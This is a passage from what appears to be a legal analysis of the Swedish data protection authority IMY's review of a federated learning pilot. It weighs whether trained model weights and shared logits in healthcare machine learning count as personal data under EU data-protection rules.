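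Valadi and colleagues, one of whom works at AI Sweden, which supported the pilot, write that because of the review, the project was not extended. They describe the danger as gradient inversion, but the attacks that concerned IMY start from the trained common model and do not need anyone's gradients. Evidence that gradient inversion fails on modern image networks therefore does not address that concern, particularly since the pilot used tabular data. IMY suggested several remedies for further study, including simpler models, less overfitting and differential privacy.

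IMY has since encouraged privacy-enhancing technology in general. According to the Swedish government, IMY recommends more public funding for research on such technology. In an April 2026 presentation, IMY called its use good, but the project under discussion used trusted execution environments, not federated learning. datenrecht.ch's *Datenschutzrechtliche Pflichten in der KI-Wertschöpfungskette* reports that IMY also refers to Opinion 28/2024 for models trained on personal data.

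Valadi and colleagues see a shift in Sweden's regulatory stance, but they cite a government inquiry, which does not speak for IMY, the Swedish data protection authority. The inquiry classes federated learning as a data-minimizing technology but still recommends combining it with other protections, because models may remember their training data. It cites IMY's 2023 report on that point, so the concern about weights remains.

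### Shared outputs and the law

No data-protection authority appears to have ruled on shared predictions or distilled models. IMY assessed weights. The EDPS and the Spanish regulator define federated learning as an exchange of model updates, such as gradients or weights.

The general rules still apply to shared logits, because a hospital's logits on public images are answers to queries, and Opinion 28/2024 takes into account what someone could learn by querying a model. Logits that reveal only a hospital's case mix describe a group and would probably not be personal data. But if the server slips a known patient's scan into the public images, the hospital's logits can reveal that this patient was in the training data, which is information about an identifiable person. Hospitals that fix the public images in advance and refuse later additions would have a stronger argument that their logits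 are anonymous, but they would still have to test that claim.
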